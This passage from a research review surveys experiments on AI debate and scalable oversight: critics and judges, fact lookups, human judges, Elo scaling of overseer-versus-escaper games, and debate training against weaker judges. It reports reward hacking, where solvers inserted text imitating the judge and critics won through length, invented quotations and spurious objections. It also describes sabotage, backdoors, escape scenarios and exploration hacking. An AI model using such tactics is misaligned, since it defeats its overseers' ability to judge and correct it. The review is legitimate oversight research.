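The first condition is better tested by comparing the critic with the judge than by comparing a model's checking with its own problem-solving. Every strong model in the experiment was better at checking answers than at producing them, whether debate worked or failed. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems scored 76 to 91 as checkers. The gap between the critic's score and the judge's score when the judge saw only the answer predicted whether debate worked. In the two failed pairings, the critic was slightly worse than the gpt-oss judge and only 0.7 points better than the Qwen3-4B judge, so neither judge had much to learn from it.

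For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as working through the problem.

| Stronger model / judge | Judge checked, no critic present | Judge checked, critic present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 98–100% | 100% |
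| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The gpt-oss judge usually checked answers when there was no critic, but when there was one, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. A critic can thus make a judge less careful. This would not be visible in the final scores, because the judge scored about the same on code with or without a critic.

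In the June results, Elasky and colleagues compared the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it ruled on correctly, when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong, on three pairings. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, one of the successes, recall fell from 87.5% when the critic was right to 46.6% when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, it fell from 90.3% to 56.4%. The critic's mistakes probably fall on harder problems, which would lower the judge's score anyway. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgement, and that the judge is likely rubber-stamping the critic's verdicts.

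If so, the Qwen judge's high checking rate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge can write out its own derivation and still arrive at whatever the critic said. A better test is to give the judge deliberately wrong critiques of right answers, and approvals of wrong ones, and count how often it overrules them. This shows whether the judge checks claims or defers to the critic, and a builder can run it on any reviewer and synthesizer.

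Five pairings are also very few for testing a rule with two conditions. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether either condition is enough alone. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, which may make them miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

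Julian Michael, who had run the earlier debates between people, raised two objections to the June results. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge can score higher by spreading its verdicts more evenly between "right" and "wrong", even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy. On the five successful tests, judges were between 2.5 and 10.9 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. These gains are smaller than the macro-F1 gains but still statistically significant. For the stronger Qwen pairing in mathematics, the gain is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but 2.5 in accuracy.

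His other objection was that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, so the system amounts to a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues accept the description. Their results are good evidence about reviewers but don't show that a judge would cope with a participant trying to deceive it.

### A few factual questions can mislead

In a small experiment from April 2026, a judge limited to a few questions did worse when it could look up facts than when it couldn't, although looking up facts should help.

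The experimenter wrote page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, each defending one answer. The judge, either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters, hadn't read the description. Before ruling, it could ask another model, which had the text, whether the text supported particular statements from the debate. That model could reply yes, no or "not addressed". The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

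| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. For the larger judge, about 28 wrong answers won when one question was allowed, compared with 6 when none were. The 39 debates with 20 questions are too few to show that a large allowance solves the problem, since a true loss rate of 5% would produce no losses in that many debates about one time in seven.

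The experimenter read the debates in which a judge had been right without asking questions but wrong after asking them, and found two main causes. One was misleading replies to the judge's questions. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention any dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The model replied "no", and the judge concluded that the honest debater had made something up. Replies like this accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

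The other cause was checking true statements that were irrelevant to the dispute. The judge picked a fact from the dishonest debater's speech, learned that it was correct, and took this as a sign that the whole argument was sound. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes followed this pattern.

A judge who knew nothing about the continents and couldn't look anything up still chose correctly 98% of the time, so the wrong side must have been easy to spot. In the sample exchange printed with the results, the dishonest debater accepted most of the facts and argued about their importance, so a lookup had little to correct and could easily confuse the judge. The same questions might have helped against a debater who invented facts.

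Both causes have practical remedies, though nobody has tested them in this setting. A reviewer can split "paid the penalty without dispute" into two claims, so that missing information about a dispute doesn't count against the claim that the penalty was paid. Before using a lookup, the judge can also write down which answer each possible result would favour. Checking a fact that would be equally true under either answer won't help the judge choose between them.

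### A calculator for the debaters

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave tools to the debaters instead of the judge. In their experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, some of the debaters had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. The researchers object to evaluating a protocol by the judge's accuracy alone, because today's models mostly tell the truth, and a judge who believed everything they said would score very well without exercising any oversight.

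Their alternative asks how much an AI gains by arguing for the true answer instead of the false one. It has the same model argue for each in turn and compares how far the judge believed it. In the version they report, the score works out as

score = 2 × (belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it − belief in the false answer when the AI argues for it).

| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
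| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with the judge asking questions | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |

A judge who decides alone with a score of 1.24 gives the true answer an average probability of about 81%. In debate, this rises to between 84% and 86%. This is a real but small advantage for honesty, and the sample is only 100 questions.

In consultancy, a consultant who argued for the truth was only 14 to 18 percentage points more believable than one who argued for a falsehood, compared with 61 points for a single argument without any exchange. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them to care only about convincing the judge, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

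The experiment provides little evidence about the calculator's effect, because the summary gives one average per protocol over five versions of the debater, two with the calculator and three without. The researchers also assumed that models with calculators wouldn't make arithmetic slips, so the false answers contained conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong quantity. A calculator can confirm every calculation in such an argument and leave the error undetected, much as looking up a true but irrelevant fact can.

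### Debaters who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest between debaters. Two strong models answer a hard exam question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step the disagreement depends on, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides.

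They tested the method on 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right, with GPT-4o-mini and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, as judges. The table gives the percentage of cases each judge got right.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
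| Both models argue separately | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The better model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The main comparison is 62.1% accuracy against 49.2% for debate. Since one of the two answers was always right, choosing at random would score 50%, so debate did not help these judges choose. Showing them two separate arguments, with no exchange, worked better than debate, and for the first pair of models it also beat Disagreement Resolution. Always taking the answer of the generally stronger model would have beaten every arrangement on average.

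The judge also contributed almost nothing. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. It behaved much like the judge that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn about, which accepts whatever it is told. The accuracy comes from the models persuading each other of the truth, and when they agree on a mistake, the judge passes it on. Jiang and colleagues call such a shared mistake an agreement trap, and they state that their method assumes honest participants.

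The advantage over debate held for the weakest judges, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. A judge too weak to follow the argument does well to accept the outcome of an honest discussion, but the discussion is then a form of collaborative debate to which the judge adds little.

### People and AI judges

The most recent experiment uses human judges and hides no information from them; their only disadvantage is that they know little about the topics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. They wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 details, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements. A judge first picked the statement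 that seemed right, then read the debate and picked again. The 507 participants were divided among five versions of the experiment, including one with consultancy and two with group discussion.

| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
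| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. People who talked to a consultant barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped people and consultancy didn't, but the two groups started 10 points apart. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, and the 9-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

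The AI judges had much less room to improve, because most of them already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why AI judges gained so much from debates about stories they could not read and so little here. They also told some AI judges to start from a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with such a belief, accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that those judges may simply have been following the instruction.

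Combining several people's votes raised the score further, from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve it. With AI judges, discussion helped only when the panel contained different models with different personas. In panels of identical models, judges who started with the right answer gave it up more often than judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

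Human judges here had no tools, verified quotations or other way to check claims, yet their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That final accuracy is still low for an overseer. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without review by experts in each field.

### Where the designs agree and conflict

Several of these experiments let the judge ask questions, and none found that it helped much. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as people who only read the transcript. Elasky and colleagues saw no significant effect in preliminary tests. Questions were associated with much worse results in the consultancies that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran, and asking a few factual questions made results worse in the experiment with invented continents. Weak judges seem to be bad at choosing questions. It may be better to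 have the participants name the fact their dispute depends on, as the theory of debate recommends, and to use the lookup to check that fact.

Verified quotations and factual questions both check claims against source data, but they had opposite effects. The quotation program applies a rule that needs no interpretation to every quotation from either side. The model that answered questions had to interpret the text, and it covered only the one to five statements the judge chose. A builder should prefer the first kind of check wherever the claim allows it, and test the second kind for wrong answers before a judge relies on it.

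The results differ more sharply for weak judges. The weakest judges gained nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments but gained the most in Jiang and colleagues'. This is because Elasky and colleagues needed a judge who could use an objection, while Jiang and colleagues needed only one who would accept an agreement. Carro and colleagues' human judges, who presumably knew the least, benefited more than most AI judges, but people and language models differ in too many ways to be placed on one scale of ability.

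All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and nearly all used prompts instead of training to make a model argue for something false. Oversight has to work when a debater argues for a falsehood and the judge can see the same material but understands less of it, and for AI judges the evidence is weakest in this situation. Kenton and colleagues report mixed results, the judge in Jiang and colleagues' debates performed at chance, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment only one of five commercial models improved significantly without an instruction to hold a particular belief.

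## Whether checking still works when the agents outrun the overseer

An overseer who understands less than the agents can usually still look up a figure or run a test, but knowing which figure to look up is harder. A capable agent can produce far more claims than anyone has time to check, and some of those claims are about things that no source records.

### Random checks and directed checks

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, one of which is false, and the overseer has time to check ten. Ten claims picked at random include the false one 5% of the time, and the overseer would have to check 190 to raise that to 95%. An opponent who points to the false claim reduces the work to a single check. If ten claims are false, ten random checks find at least one of them about 41% of the time, and 51 checks do so 95% of the time. Even then, the overseer learns only that the report is unreliable, but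 an opponent could list all ten errors.

This comparison assumes that the opponent examines every claim and identifies the false one, and that one lookup can settle the matter. Directed checking keeps much of its advantage with a less reliable opponent. An opponent that finds the error half the time gives the overseer a 50% chance of catching it, ten times the chance from ten random checks. If the opponent raises 19 mistaken objections along with the correct one, the overseer needs about ten checks on average to reach the error.

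But an opponent that tends to make the same mistakes as the author may not find any of them. Random checks don't depend on the opponent, so the overseer should keep doing a few. Even if ten random claims all turn out to be true, the overseer can be 95% confident only that at most about 50 of the 200 are false.

The opponent's work also takes compute. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing verified reasoning data, compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. Over three runs of each, the judge accepted an average of 24.7 of the 137 wrong answers, and the debate system accepted 3.0. The debate system also rejected fewer of the 58 correct answers, 21.0 against 27.7. However, it used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the judge used one. *VeRA* attributes the gain to the exchange and the extra compute together, so the comparison doesn't show how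 much directed checking helps when both systems use the same amount of compute.

An overseer can do without an opponent if each check has a known chance of exposing a false answer. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer based only on the checks it passes, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false answer. If that chance were at most one in four, a false answer would pass five checks less than once in 1,000 attempts. This limit must hold regardless of what the model said earlier, because its replies influence which question the person asks next. Looking up one random claim in the 200-claim report is a much weaker check, because it would miss a single false claim 99.5% of the time.

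Directed checking also requires a dispute that can be narrowed to one point. In a design that Anthropic (2023) described, the judge reads the whole exchange instead. Anthropic's researchers expected this design to be less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to settle and others perhaps impossible.

### Claims that no available data can settle

A directed check can end in a lookup only if some source contains the answer. For forecasts, causes, research plans and value judgements, the source usually covers only part of the claim, as these examples from the sales report show.

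| Claim | What an overseer can check now | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: sales will pass June's level in January | Past sales and the arithmetic | Whether the growth will continue |
| Cause: the price rise caused July's fall | The dates, and whether sales also fell in regions where prices stayed the same | Whether something else changed at the same time |
| Research plan: the company should survey its former customers next | Whether it has their addresses and enough money | Whether a different study would teach it more |
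| Value judgement: higher profit is worth lower sales | The profit and sales figures | How much each matters to the owners |

A critic can still help by attacking the part of a claim that an overseer can check. For example, the claim that a price rise reduced sales is doubtful if sales fell just as much in a region where prices stayed the same. Forecasts can be checked later, so an overseer can keep a record of how often a reviewer's doubts were justified. Value judgements can't be checked even then. In the holiday debate that OpenAI used to introduce the method, a judge can check how long a passport takes to arrive, but only the traveller can decide between glaciers and beaches.

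In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss a different problem, which arises with research plans. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that does AI research, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements. They also doubt that debate can handle all the remaining questions. An experienced researcher may recognise from past projects that an idea will fail, but be unable to explain why step by step. A debate that requires such steps could reject this good judgement.

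The same requirement can let a false conclusion through. Suppose an agent argues that active customers increased this year and that active customers bring in most of the revenue. In the first claim, "active" means anyone who logged in, and in the second it means only those who bought something. Each claim is true under its own definition, so a judge who examines just one finds nothing wrong. Some debate protocols use cross-examination to punish such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, on which Buhl and colleagues base their argument, does not.

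The experimental support for critique comes mostly from tasks with definite answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They describe debate as a tool for verifiable domains and say that its use elsewhere needs further validation. Pitre and colleagues found that discussion of moral judgements turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse, so the gains may not carry over to tasks without definite answers.

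### How success changes as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", a system trying to defeat oversight. Language models played each other in both roles, and the researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(400/400))). The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

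In the debate game run by Engels and colleagues, models (the Houdinis) defended opposite answers for three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) who could not see the source text picked a side. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of them, models with higher general ratings were better judges, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role. The researchers consider the main pattern promising because better judges were more accurate and more persuasive debaters did not cancel that gain.

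They fitted lines to these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
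| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Success generally falls as the gap between the agents and the overseer grows, and for debate it falls towards 50%.

These estimates go beyond the data, in which the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. In the backdoor games, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. That is mildly reassuring for code review, though the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and Engels and colleagues prompted them to deceive instead of training them to.

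The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step has a smaller gap in ability, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a 400-point gap, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides.

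| Oversight steps | Sides evenly matched at equal general ability | Overseer 400 points better at equal general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Nesting can therefore extend an advantage the overseer already has, but can't create one. Access to source data might provide such an advantage, since a lookup takes the overseer little effort and the overseen agent can't change the number by arguing. Engels and colleagues did not test this, because their judges and code inspectors worked only from what they read.

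### Who checks a reviewer that is as capable as the agents

An overseer less capable than the agents may need a reviewer as capable as they are, and must then decide whether to trust it. The reviewer's objections are the easier part to check. If it reports that a figure is wrong, it can name the cell in the table, and if it reports that a function fails, it can supply an input that causes the failure. The overseer can then check the cell or run the function without understanding how the reviewer found the error.

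When a reviewer approves a report, the overseer has no specific objection to check, so the approval's value depends on how many errors the reviewer misses. Suppose 20% of reports contain a false claim and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If it finds 90% of the bad reports, an approved report still has a 2.4% chance of containing a false claim. If it finds only half, the chance is 11%. The overseer can estimate the miss rate by planting errors in sound reports, but a capable reviewer may recognise planted errors and treat them differently.

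A second reviewer helps only if its evidence or its mistakes differ from the first one's. The systems may also share an interest in approving one another's work, and then their agreement would not be evidence that the work is correct. The chain of reviews has to end in a check outside the systems, such as a lookup, a program run or a person's judgement on a question small enough to answer.

### When verdicts become rewards

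Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but almost all the experiments measure judges' verdicts on answers from models that have already been trained. A judge that wrongly accepts a certain kind of bad answer normally errs only when that kind comes up, but if its verdicts are used as rewards, the model being trained learns to give that kind of answer more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

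The effort needed to check claims also affects what the agent learns. Suppose a false claim earns one point if nobody catches it. If checks catch it 5% of the time, the penalty for being caught has to exceed 19 points to make lying unprofitable. If an opponent exposes it half the time, a penalty of just over one point is enough.

In an early study of debate training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Accuracy did not improve in the same way when they trained a consultant, a model that argues for one answer without an opponent, to persuade the judge. Their untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the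 wrong answer half the time, so the researchers first trained the judge to be better calibrated. Showing the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that hearing both sides mattered more than the rebuttals. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy on assigned answers, not whether the trained model gave better answers of its own.

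In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled many of the model's own solutions to each problem and picked those that a weaker judge rated highest. This was a substitute for training, which the researchers assumed would push the model in the same direction. On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic produced solutions that convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on code and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The main test used 28 questions, and the method can't show whether a trick learned on one question would spread to others.

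### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the full training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers trained one comparison run directly on the answer key, and otherwise used the key only to measure results.

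| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but the gain is only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain by treating several answers to the same question as independent.

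They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert text that imitated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This matters when there is no answer key, because developers then can't see when to stop training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted half of each batch to the solver, so slower training may explain part of the delay.

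The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words, and they expect critics to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them. Even with the limit, the critic stopped conceding that correct solutions were correct. Its instructions told it to confirm them, but its reward came only from objecting. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems with a similar outcome, in which solutions improved but the critic won through spurious objections.

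The researchers also widened the gap by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easier to fool, with or without a critic. Adding a rebuttal by the solver brought accuracy almost back to what the stronger judge had achieved with only a critic. But the extra round did not make the debaters more honest. Critics paired with the weakened judge often invented quotations, and solvers responded with capital letters and accusations.

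This is the most direct of these experiments on training against a weaker judge, but the gap between judge and solver was small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the trained solver peaked at about 75%. A person overseeing a system that does things no person can do would be in a much worse position.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A strong critic may correctly identify a wrong solution but fail to convince a weaker judge. Numerical claims largely avoid this problem if the critic can point to a figure that the judge can look up.

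*ReCrit* (2026) replaces the persuasion reward with one based on how a critique affects an answer's correctness. Training rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer and for keeping a right one under criticism, and penalises it for giving up a right one. It therefore targets the fix and spoil rates, which determine whether revision is worthwhile. The method improved accuracy on scientific questions for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. However, it requires knowing which answers were right, and developers most need oversight on tasks where they don't know this. Extending the method to open-ended tasks would require stronger judges.

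### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would need to establish before relying on debate training. Their example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer has to defend four claims:

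- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- The share stays small in use, because developers keep training the agent through debates about its work.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce, such as an objection it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. Kenton and colleagues' results bear on a simpler part of the claim, whether training settles. When they matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the run, and they saw no clear sign of the two cycling between strategies.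 Training therefore seemed to settle, but with the critic objecting to almost everything.

The second claim holds only if the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning and human judgements have no large systematic errors. Judges' random errors tend to average out over training, but the agent can exploit a consistent bias, such as the judge's preference for long critiques. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest conditions to meet.

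The last claim depends on the setting. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, or about two per run. That is tolerable if sabotaging a project takes 20 bad actions, but not if one is enough. Ten runs that could coordinate would also reach 20, so Buhl and colleagues have the developer reset the data centre after each run. They concede that a sufficiently dangerous system probably won't meet this condition, and that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

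### The cases for optimism and doubt

Optimists argue that debate uses the stronger system's ability to help the judge. A fixed judge falls behind as the solver improves, but a critic trained alongside the solver improves too. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael emphasised that debate was the only protocol his group tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Kenton and colleagues think their results also support debate, since it kept the judge reliable during training and recovered even when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. They call that test fairly mild, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop so easily. Buhl and colleagues are also hopeful, and think a small error rate might be acceptable in careful uses in alignment research.

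Doubters mainly worry that persuasion may improve faster than accuracy. Arcadia Alignment's researchers, who work on debate themselves, expect this risk to be greatest on questions that are hard to verify. The training experiments don't rule it out, because they used mathematics, code and puzzles, where developers could train on the answers and would not need debate. Kenton and colleagues also accept that judges may find persuasive or flattering arguments much harder to resist where there is no objective answer, and they call the transfer to such tasks the most critical open question. Forecasting would be one way to test it, since the judge would have no answer during training and the experimenters could score the model's forecasts after the events.
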